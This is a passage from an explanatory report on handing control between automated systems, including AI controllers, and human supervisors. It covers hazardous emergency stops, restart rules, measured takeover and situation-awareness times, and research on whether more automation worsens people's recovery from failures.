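This single simulated scenario, with thresholds that the researchers set by hand, shows that the framework can prevent a deadlock, but not that it prevents injuries. Markaj and colleagues assume that the software assigning control is reliable and place it above the safety-critical layer, so the vehicles still need their own detectors and brakes. They also state that control moves between software systems, whereas most earlier research concerned transfers between a person and a machine. The halt comes closest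 to a handoff to a supervisor, but the framework does not specify who gives the clearance or what that person would need to know.

### When stopping is dangerous

Critics of automatic fallback point out that stopping a machine does not always make it safe. For example, if a container crane's trolley is moving at 2 metres per second and stops instantly, a container on 20 metres of rope will swing about 2 × √(20 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 2.9 metres to each side without damping. A slower stop that follows the swing is safer for anyone standing nearby.

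Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements. Loads must not creep dangerously or fall freely, even if the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine. A forklift holding a pallet at the top of a rack therefore needs a mechanism that keeps the forks up without power. This mechanism prevents the forks from dropping in a power cut, but it doesn't stop a torn load from slowly slipping off them.

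Stopping in a live traffic lane transfers the risk to other people. A lorry following at 90 km/h needs 112.5 metres to stop, covering 50 metres during a 2-second reaction and 62.5 metres while braking at 5 metres per second squared. If its driver can see only 100 metres around a bend, the lorry will hit a vehicle that has stopped there. Reaching the hard shoulder is much better, but the failing vehicle has to sense the road and steer for perhaps another half a minute. It needs a second set of sensors, steering and brakes that can do this after the first has failed. Reaching a safer state generally requires more equipment to keep working after the fault.

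A forklift that stops across a fire exit becomes dangerous only when someone needs the exit. The supervisor can use the supervisory function to move it to a safe position, but only if the truck's protective devices work. If the truck stopped because its scanner failed, someone on site has to move it, and nobody should be doing that during a fire. The warehouse can avoid the problem by letting trucks cross the exit only when there is room to stop on the other side.

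Chemical reactions can continue after the controls have shut down. Consider a reactor at 80°C with a limit of 130°C, in which the full reaction would heat the contents by 150°C if nothing cooled them. The highest temperature after the feed closes and the cooling fails is roughly:

highest temperature = current temperature + unreacted share × 150°C

If 40% of the full charge is in the vessel unreacted, the temperature reaches 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 140°C, which is above the limit. Closing the feed is safe only if the unreacted share is below a third. A plant could feed the reactor slowly enough to stay well below that, so that a closed feed is a safe state. Otherwise it needs cooling or a way to quench the reaction that works without the controller. If engineers cannot provide that either, Bainbridge's advice against building such a process applies.

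AI agents that work only in software can also stop at a bad moment. An agent that rebooks freight might halt after cancelling one haulier and before booking another, leaving the goods without transport. Its designer has to decide where it may pause and whether it should finish or reverse a half-completed step.

Even where stopping is safe, unnecessary stops delay deliveries, can halt several machines at once, and give managers a reason to shrink the detection fields. The case for automatic fallback still holds, but stopping is only a first guess at the safe state. For some processes, the safe state is continued cooling or slow movement to the roadside.

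### Restarting on a wrong understanding

An automatic stop gives the supervisor time to understand the situation, but he may not use that time. Suppose a forklift has stopped for false detections 40 times this month. When it stops again, the supervisor expects another false alarm and presses start after a glance at the camera. This time, a worker is reaching under the raised load to free a strip of wrap. The truck's scanner sweeps along the floor and may not detect an arm at chest height.

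Under European Union rules, a machine may generally restart after a stop only if someone deliberately operates a control. Releasing an emergency stop button must not by itself restart the machine. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning before it starts, early enough for people to get away or prevent the start.

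A machine in automatic mode may restart automatically if this creates no hazardous situation. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the standard's second edition, includes a section on avoiding automatic restarts. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition makes an exception for certain hazard zones. A truck may restart there without person detection if it has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on at least one side or in the direction of travel, and if this is acceptable under a risk assessment. The exception depends on a person having room to step aside, which is less certain if they are kneeling beside the truck to clear a jam.

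Most of these rules concern whether someone is in the way. A supervisor can satisfy them and still be wrong about why the machine stopped. If he restarts the forklift with the overweight pallet because its aisle is empty, nobody is in danger until the truck lifts the load. Restarting in small steps would limit the damage. He could first have the truck raise the pallet a few centimetres, too low for anything to fall far, and check the scale again.

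Taking small steps does not help if the first one causes the harm. When a stirrer stops in a reactor, the ingredients may separate into layers and hardly react, so the temperature looks normal. If the supervisor thinks the stirrer is the only problem and switches it back on, he mixes the accumulated ingredients and can start a violent reaction within seconds. The reactor may have been in this state for an hour, and he would have needed that hour to work out how much had not yet reacted.

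## How long people take to regain control and understanding

Researchers have measured how quickly people regain control mostly with car drivers in simulators. These drivers brake or steer about 3 seconds after a takeover request. They need roughly 7 to 12 seconds to see where the other cars are, 20 seconds or more to judge how fast those cars are moving relative to their own, and 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. These figures come from separate experiments with different people and tasks, so they don't add up to a total or form one driver's timeline. Most of the numbers are different for supervisors at remote desks or in control rooms, although some of the reasons behind them still apply.

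### Time to first action

The figure of about 3 seconds comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, measured from the takeover request, or from the hazard itself if the car gave no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

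The studies reported 520 averages for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and probably saw no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between the ability to take over quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a group with a slow average may have been able to take over faster.

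Comparisons within studies show what difference a single change made:

| Change | Effect on average time |
|---|---|
| More time available instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Being able to expect the request | −0.54 s |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s |
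| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, expectation and type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

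The effect of practice matters when handoffs are rare. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the averages describe drivers who had already taken over a few minutes earlier. Real supervisors may have much less practice. In 2019, Waymo's test cars in California handed over to a human once every 13,182 miles, so a test driver covering 26,000 miles a year would have taken over about twice.

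Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which the effects multiply. It starts from 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover with an audible request and no other traffic, when the driver is looking at something he isn't holding. Low urgency multiplies this time by 1.59, a device in the hand by 1.26, other road users by 1.20 and the lack of an audible request by 1.24. With all four, the average is 2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.24 ≈ 6.4 seconds, which covers only the time until the driver first acts.

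The averages also leave out people who never reacted. If 19 drivers respond after 3 seconds and the twentieth hits the obstacle without reacting, the reported average is still 3 seconds.

### Safety drivers in real cars

Takeover times on real roads look even shorter. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the reviewers calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. A haulier might conclude that simulators exaggerate how long people take.

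However, most of these people were probably safety drivers. Until 2020, the law required every self-driving car tested on public roads to have a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*). A safety driver expects failures, watches the road and has nothing in his hands, and people react fastest in these conditions. A warehouse supervisor typing a report while eight trucks run has none of these advantages. The manufacturers' figures are useful as a lower limit on the time a supervisor would need, because a distracted supervisor is unlikely to be faster than an alert driver.

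### Why a limit set on the average fails slower people

Most people respond fairly quickly but a minority take much longer, so the average is a poor guide to the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between a group's average response time and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual times spread. Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore also tend to widen the spread. If a designer always adds 2 seconds to the average, the margin will be decent in easy situations but poor in hard ones.

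One of the studies that Liang and colleagues list can serve as an example. Older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take over when there was no urgency, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for lopsided data of this kind, the share of late responses depends on the limit as follows:

| Limit | Late responses |
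|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the average) | 42% |
| 6.17 s (the average plus one standard deviation) | 14% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1% |

The percentages are probably too high for an emergency, because some of these drivers would have hurried if they had needed to. But they may be too low for real work, because the curve is based on people who were awake and taking part in an experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages cannot show how much time is safe.

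Setting a time limit at the average does more harm if the same people are slow every time. Suppose one plant operator reliably needs about 3 minutes to deal with an alarm and another needs about 6. If the limit is the average, 4.5 minutes, the first operator will almost always succeed and the second will almost always fail. The overall failure rate of about half would not show that the plant is safe on some shifts and not on others.

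Handoff times vary most when there is no time pressure. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control in non-critical conditions. According to EE World, they warned against using data from emergencies to design ordinary handoffs, because drivers could get too little warning. Warehouses face the same problem because most of their handoffs are routine, and a time limit based on drivers in emergencies would rush people unnecessarily.

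### Time to understanding

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how understanding grows with viewing time. They showed 34 young drivers animated videos of a three-lane motorway, as seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. The videos lasted 1 to 20 seconds. After each one, participants placed the other cars on a top-down view of the road and indicated how fast each was going relative to their own car.

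Participants placed the cars more accurately after watching longer videos, but the improvement levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest video tested. A driver needs to know the speeds as well as the positions to anticipate what comes next, such as which gap is about to close.

The 20-second figure is partly due to the small speed differences in the experiment, where every car drove within 2.5 metres per second of the participant's speed. A car that is 1.25 metres per second faster gains only about 9 metres in 7 seconds and 25 metres in 20. People would notice a larger difference sooner. Other conditions made the task easier, since participants only had to watch and knew that questions would follow. Someone who has just looked up from another task may take longer.

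Two simulator studies tested whether drivers noticed latent hazards, places where a danger could appear but had not yet. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel and colleagues, 2016), drivers took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, they needed at least 8 seconds to detect it as well as they did when they had been driving all along. In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, participants played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. Those given 4 seconds looked at 29% of the latent hazards, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47%.

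Lu, Happee and de Winter later concluded from this kind of research that a visually distracted driver needs about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. That estimate is reasonable for knowing where the other cars are but too short for judging small differences in speed. It has little bearing on how long a supervisor needs to find out why a machine could not continue.

A good takeover depends on spare capacity as well as understanding. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulated takeovers by 57 drivers, who had 7 seconds before a collision. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but how well they took over depended more on their spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. Both measures relied partly on the drivers'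 own ratings, so some of the apparent awareness may have been confidence. Still, a supervisor who knows exactly what is wrong with a truck could plausibly mishandle it because he has too much else to do.

### Time to stable control

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied how people drive after taking back control from an automated car. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every 6 minutes. In another, it switched off when the driver looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At the motorway speed of 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

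After roughly the first 10 seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the automation had switched off on schedule than if it had switched off precisely when they were looking elsewhere. Merat and colleagues attribute this to expectation, but attention could equally explain it.

How long a person takes to reach stable control depends on the precision the job requires. After a scheduled switch, the standard deviation of the drivers' lane position was 27 centimetres. A motorway lane is wide enough for that much variation, but the same error would make a remote forklift operator miss the fork openings of a pallet. A driver who was steady enough for a motorway after 10 seconds might not be steady enough for a loading dock after 40 seconds.

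People can also respond quickly to a handover but then perform poorly. In a 2009 experiment described in Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than when driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness.

Recordings from real roads show danger increasing after the person has taken over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers by people using systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Many of these drivers had received no takeover request, so Wang and Zhou followed the time to collision instead of a response time:

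time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the switch than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Many drivers had begun to brake while the automation was still on, so this is not a reaction time. Braking takes a moment to build up. If the gap is 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds, and it keeps falling until the car is slowing by more than 5² ÷ 20 = 1.25 metres per second squared relative to the one ahead.

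These drivers were not necessarily slow, because a low point after the takeover is also expected when people intervene in response to a closing gap. The duration of the conflict is more informative. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing cases were resolved within about 2 seconds and three-quarters within 5. In the remaining quarter, drivers who were meant to be watching the road had still not restored the earlier margin after 5 seconds.

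### When a longer warning stops helping

Earlier warnings give drivers more time to regain control, which helps if they need 20 seconds to judge speeds and 40 to steer steadily. In their review, Liang and colleagues argue that a warning can also come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm, or find it annoying and trust the car less. They propose an upside-down U curve, on which results improve with more warning time, peak and then decline gently.

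This curve is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured all of it. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommended warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, with 6 seconds of the recommended warning left. But eight of the eleven studies recommended the longest warning they had tested or a longer one, so they could not have found the point at which more time does harm. The studies also had different aims. One that tested warnings of up to 60 seconds found 10 seconds acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Another, based on older people's preferences, favoured 45 seconds over 15.

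Liang and colleagues conclude that the car should predict how long the individual driver needs in the current situation and add a buffer. The buffer has to cover both errors in the prediction and the time needed for the manoeuvre. A predictor that works for the average driver would have the same problem as using an average, but the problem would be harder to notice.

In industry, a supervisor who is warned 10 minutes before he must take over a forklift may start another task and forget the handoff, so a second alert shortly beforehand seems sensible.

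### From the driver's seat to a remote desk

A distracted driver is already in the vehicle and can look up to see the road, hear the engine and feel the car brake, whereas a remote operator may begin with a message on a screen and no view of the scene. Mutzenich and colleagues argue that the usual classifications of automated driving overlook this difference, and recommend interfaces that give the operator a stronger sense of being in the vehicle. Sound may help, because a driver can partly tell from engine and tyre noise where a nearby car is. Lu and colleagues deliberately removed such cues from their videos, so in this respect their participants resembled a remote operator with a silent camera.

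Few response times have been published for remote operators of lorries, yard vehicles, cranes and ships, compared with thousands for car drivers, so an estimate has to add up the time each stage takes. For example, a yard tractor, which moves trailers around a depot, might stop between two rows of trailers. Its remote operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to end a phone call and find the tractor on his screen, and 5 to connect to the cameras. He then needs 12 seconds to take in the layout and 20 to work out why the tractor stopped and decide what to do. In total, 51 seconds pass before he touches the joystick. Only the 12-second figure has any experimental basis, and it comes from people watching an orderly motorway.

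In this example, a time limit based on the 2.72 seconds from the driving studies would expire before the operator had noticed the alert. Worse, the limit might lead the depot to reward fast responses, and operators can respond within 3 seconds only by acting without seeing the yard.

Remote operators also do different jobs, so the time they need has to be measured differently. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a shuttle service in Texas whose remote operator authorises a restart after the vehicle has stopped for a person or an object. The operator has to understand the scene but doesn't have to steer. In Nissan's system, the operator draws a path around an obstacle and the car follows it. Time to stable control is relevant only when the operator drives the vehicle remotely. Mutzenich and colleagues cite an argument that giving instructions takes less training and carries less risk of human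 error than remote driving. It should also take less time, although a wrong instruction given after a hasty look is no safer than a steering error.

Zhang and colleagues note that the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from simulators to real roads, and this applies even more when carrying driving results over to warehouses. A remote operator will probably also respond faster to an audible alert than to a silent icon on the screen, and an operator with something in his hands will start later than one without. An operator's first handoff of a given kind should be slower than the second. But the 1.33 seconds that a handheld device adds to a driver's takeover time can't be used to estimate how long a supervisor needs to put down a half-finished repair.

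### Cranes, ships and process plants

The time a person needs to see that something is changing depends on how fast it changes. A container hanging from a crane on 20 metres of rope takes about 9 seconds to swing out and back. An operator whose camera opens in the middle of a swing may have to watch for half that time to see how far the container travels. If a tank is 60% full and will overflow in 20 minutes, its level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute, so a display that shows whole percentages changes only every 30 seconds.

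Designers can shorten the time supervisors need to understand a situation by giving them displays that a driver looking through a windscreen doesn't have. A graph of the last half-hour immediately shows how a tank's readings are changing, and a screen can show every vehicle's speed as a number. If the sensors are accurate, supervisors in a well-equipped control room may not need the 20 seconds or more that Lu and colleagues found drivers needed to judge relative speeds.

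Most of the response time on a ship may be the time the ship takes to slow down. A ship that moves at 6 metres per second and can slow by only 0.01 metres per second squared (invented figures) needs 10 minutes and 1.8 kilometres to stop. An extra 30 seconds of orientation matters little if the operator at the shore control centre has 20 minutes, but a great deal if he has 11. He must also judge where other ships will be in 10 minutes, and an experiment with 20-second videos does not measure how long that takes.

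Operators in process plants usually have minutes to respond, compared with seconds for drivers on the road. These times are set limits, not measurements of how long operators take. When minutes are available, the first second or two of a response matters much less than it does on the road.

The skew in response times probably carries over, and it changes the assessment of the tank that overflows in 20 minutes. In drills for that tank, the median response took 6 minutes and the 95th percentile was 13, with 16 minutes available. If these times also follow a log-normal curve, the average is 6.7 minutes, and about four responses in ten would exceed a limit set at that average. With the full 16 minutes, about one in 50 would be too late. If other work delays the supervisor's start by 5 minutes, only 11 minutes remain, and about one in ten would be too late.

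## Whether more automation makes supervisors worse at taking over

How fast the tank supervisor responds may also depend on the degree of automation, which is how much of the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting the AI controller did before it handed over control. If the controller only predicted when the tank would be full, the supervisor has been deciding when to close the valve himself. If it also operated the valve, he may not have made that decision for weeks.

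Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work but make people worse at taking over when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, trace the name of this "lumberjack effect" to the saying that taller trees fall harder, and think people recover worse because they have lost situation awareness. If they are right, a plant cannot have both the best routine output and the safest handoffs.

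### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis by Wickens and three colleagues. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks included simulated process control, air traffic control and drone supervision. Most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts in the task.

To rank the systems, the meta-analysis divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the tank, these would be reading the level, calculating when the tank will overflow, deciding to close the valve and closing it. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later stage.

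| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations are Kendall's tau values, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step. The meta-analysis used rankings because few of the original experiments reported how large their effects were. An experiment with two degrees of automation scored −1 if people did significantly worse with the higher one, whether by 5% or by 50%. It scored 0 if the difference was not significant, even if only because it had few participants. The −0.34 therefore indicates that declines were fairly common, but it does not measure how many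 seconds people lost or how many more errors they made.

The evidence for the declines is also weaker than the evidence for the routine benefit. Five of the nine experiments found worse manual performance after a breakdown. Five of eleven found lower situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Both average declines were statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction, but neither would be significant in the more common two-sided test (p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10).

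The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only supplied or analysed information with automation that also helped to choose the action. The correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this is an average of two results, because only two of the six experiments measured such performance. In the experiment with the coloured boxes, students who chose the actions and left the computer to carry them out recovered poorly, which casts some doubt on the idea that choosing actions keeps people ready.

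The meta-analysis found no intermediate degree of automation that brings benefits without drawbacks. It recommends that designers concerned about recovery give people some role in both choosing and carrying out actions. The benefit of doing so depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose extra automation saves a warehouse 10 hours of work a month but makes each recovery 2 hours longer. The warehouse then saves time overall if it has fewer than five failures a month. This calculation excludes injuries and damage, which in a chemical plant could outweigh the time saved.

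### Expert crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that these results apply to real control rooms. In a 2018 article, they argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so experiments with simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in a complex plant. Their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), used licensed operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant.

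Eight crews of three worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and with three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, a valve that should have closed stayed open, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

Crews' measured awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it should fall. The effect also predicts changes in workload and worse handling of the valve failure, but neither appeared. The study concludes that designers should be careful about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

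Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* gives statistics for what appears to be the same experiment. The rise in awareness, which contradicts the lumberjack effect, was only just significant (p = 0.05). The operators' own ratings of how far they had fallen out of the loop supported the effect, with a p-value that rounds to zero. The evidence against the effect is therefore statistically weaker, but it comes from a test of the operators' knowledge rather than from their opinions.

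The two researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with automated procedures in a French nuclear simulator. The automation made participants more efficient at routine work and had no effect on their situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This result is less relevant than it looks, because most participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They also worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

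Jamieson and Skraaning also searched data from what appears to be the plant start-up experiment described earlier for moments when operators had lost track of the process, and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. They did not compare this with a less automated start-up, so the result cannot show what effect the automation had.

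In a different reanalysis, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the degree of automation can be measured in real work. Experts had sorted six nuclear scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this by counting how many controllers, protection systems and automatic programs were active in each scenario, for how long, and how often people did the work by hand. Almost any ranking of the scenarios was possible, depending on the formula. This is a serious problem for giving a whole plant a single score, but it matters less for a designer comparing two versions of one tool, such as a forklift that proposes a route and one that also drives it.

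### Whether the valve or the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the nuclear experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working. They argue that a proper test would require the procedure system itself to become unavailable or make a mistake, such as suggesting a wrong step. A system that helps crews manage faults may well improve their response to a fault as long as the system works.

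If the tank's inlet valve sticks while the AI controller is running, the controller can report the problem and suggest what to do. If the controller itself crashes, the supervisor has to control the tank without its advice. An experiment on the stuck valve therefore cannot show how the supervisor would cope with a crash.

Even so, the stuck valve is a realistic case, because many handoffs begin when the automation is working as designed but something around it has gone wrong, such as the torn wrap on the forklift's pallet. The nuclear experiment is some evidence that more automation need not make experts worse at handling such problems. It provides little evidence about automation that gives wrong advice or stops without warning, the cases where the lumberjack effect predicts the greatest harm.

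The disagreement led to a wider exchange in 2024 about what an automation failure is. Skraaning and Jamieson had proposed a classification to encourage more realistic experiments. Its three main categories can be matched with cases from earlier sections:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function or its own logic or hardware fails | The tank's controller crashes |
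| Systemic failure | The automation acts on bad data, works outside the conditions it was designed for or hides a fault in the equipment | The level sensor sticks at 60%, or an autopilot compensates for a failing engine |
| Breakdown in interaction | People cannot tell what the automation is doing or which mode it is in | A crew enters a rate of descent when it means an angle |

After the controller crashes, the supervisor must do without it, but when a sensor sticks, the supervisor must first realise that a controller that is still working is wrong. The same degree of automation is probably not best for both cases.

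Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary classification. They argue that, for an operator, any fault that removes the automation's support or makes it misbehave is a failure of the automation, whichever part broke. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points out that the concept becomes less useful as it covers more of the surrounding system, and she favours allowing several definitions. That is reasonable as long as each experiment states which kind of failure it tested, because averaging results for a crashed controller with results for a stuck valve would hide the difference that matters most to a designer.

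A review of driving studies in the 2024 exchange found only two that had tested systemic failures. Most used situations in which the automation behaved in an unexpected or hidden way. Takeover times measured in driving simulators may therefore be a poor guide to how drivers respond when the automation is acting with high confidence on data from a faulty sensor.

### Awareness of what, and how many crews

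The nuclear experiment measured situation awareness by having crews rate, after each scenario, how important eight process parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. SAGAT would have tested whether operators knew the parameters' current values. Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the ratings partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

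Questions asked at the end of the scenario also don't measure how quickly an operator understood the problem. An operator who took 10 minutes to discover the open valve could still answer them well, but what he knew in the first minute is more important for a handoff.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of situation awareness is sufficiently validated for process control, so critics can make this complaint about any study. They also reported that questionnaire scores changed with the scenario in another simulator experiment. This shows that the questionnaire measures something, but that may not be awareness at the moment of failure. The rise in awareness in the nuclear experiment is therefore weak evidence that automation left operators better prepared to take over.

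Wickens and colleagues also think eight crews may have been too few to reveal a decline in performance. If the slowdown from a higher degree of automation varied between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, the average slowdown would have to be about 70 seconds for an experiment with eight crews to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An experiment of this size would usually miss an average slowdown of 40 seconds, which could matter in a plant where crews have only minutes to act. However, the small number of crews does not explain why measured awareness went up.

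In all four scenarios, each crew also faced a valve that stayed open. After the first scenario, the crews probably expected another fault, so the later ones were poor tests of how they handled surprise. Varying the order in which crews used the four versions helps spread this effect across the versions, but it cannot make a fourth failure as unexpected as the first.

Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance. It could test whether more automation makes crews worse at handling failures, but not whether it also improves their routine work. Wickens and colleagues see this as another reason why the experiment did not fully test the lumberjack effect. This is their least important objection for judging a handoff, because the supervisor's recovery is the part that has to be safe.

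Other experiments in realistic settings are inconclusive. Jamieson and Skraaning list four from the 2014 meta-analysis, none of which found a significant decline in situation awareness. But one had only six participants, and another had only three for each degree of automation. The largest of the four to report results for automation failures, by Metzger and Parasuraman, tested 20 air traffic controllers with an aid that detects conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but not significantly so. These results are compatible with no effect and also with one large enough to matter for safety.

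Defenders of the lumberjack effect also explain the mixed results by how people use the time that automation frees. They can use it to understand the situation better, but if they have other tasks, they spend it on those and lose track of the process. The nuclear crews had no competing task. A supervisor of eight forklifts has seven others to attend to, so more automation on one truck could leave him knowing less about it. This explanation is plausible and fits the earlier finding that people missed failures mainly when they had other work. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that the number of tasks changed the effect, but it included too few experiments to rule out a difference.

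In one list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% involved poor awareness or people who were out of the loop, which shows that experienced professionals also have these problems. But the list contains only flights on which something went wrong with the automation, and it has no comparison group of similar flights with less automation. It therefore cannot show that the accident rate rises with the degree of automation, or that the benefits are too small to justify the risk. In *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, Wickens describes the human response to failures of highly automated systems as more "catastrophic". The accidents illustrate that possibility, which the rank correlations from the laboratory cannot measure.

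### Rail signallers during a platform closure

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson made a rare comparison of three degrees of automation that rail signallers actually use at work. Six signallers, each with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box, each completed three 30-minute sessions on a training simulator. In the manual condition, they set the route for every train. In the middle condition, they could preset a path that trains would follow until someone cancelled it. In the most automated condition, software used the timetable to set routes and decide which train should go first.

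After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, so the signallers had to send trains around it. They rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The simulator scored how well they kept to the timetable over the whole session.

| Condition | Workload before the closure | Workload after the closure | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sets the routes | 1.8 | 3.7 | 85% |
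| Preset paths | 3.3 | 4.4 | 82% |
| Manual | 4.4 | 5.5 | 75% |

The software, the most automated condition, produced the lowest workload and the best and most consistent scores. Scores with preset paths were not significantly lower, so fairly simple automation provided much of the benefit. After the closure, workload rose by 1.9 points with the software, compared with about 1.1 in the other two conditions. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers had to work to regain their understanding of the traffic. Even after this increase, signallers using the software rated their workload lower than manual signallers did before the closure.

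With the software running, the signallers spent on average about 6 minutes of each 15-minute phase leaning back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they worked manually. When the platform closed, they leaned back much less and watched actively about as much as in the other conditions. These six people apparently became involved again when they needed to, but the experiment did not measure how long that took.

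Signallers controlled the software by placing electronic reminders on signals, which stopped it from setting routes there. The reminders are mainly safety devices, but signallers also use them to force the decisions they want. This gave them a partial handoff, in which they managed the traffic around the closed platform while the software kept routing trains elsewhere. A warehouse supervisor could similarly close one aisle to automated forklifts without stopping all of them.

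The software never failed during the experiment, so the results do not show that signallers could take over safely if it did. Each session's single score also covers both ordinary running and the closure, so strong performance before the closure could hide weaker performance after it. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because there was no validated way to measure it in signalling. Their results support the lumberjack effect's claim about routine work but do not test its claim about automation failure. They do suggest that having the software during a disruption is better than having no help.

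### A steam generator and a chemical plant

High automation also performed well in normal use in more recent control-room experiments. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of dividing the work of controlling a simulated steam generator. Two of the more automated schemes, "consensual operation" and "high automation", had the best combined effectiveness.

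A combined measure can hide the trade-off that matters for a handoff, because a scheme that is much better in routine operation but slightly worse after a failure may have the best total. Asking operators for consent also does not keep them in the loop, as Kaber and Endsley argued about people who merely accept or reject a computer's choices. A plant that adopted one of these schemes would have to test separately what happens when the automation stops or proposes the wrong action.

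Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied AI that advised people and left the action to them. Forty-seven participants handled faults, such as a failed pressure control on a methanol tank, in a simulated formaldehyde plant. All had written procedures on the screen. About half also had an AI system that named the likely cause, sometimes before the alarm, showed the relevant step, and could recommend an exact controller setting.

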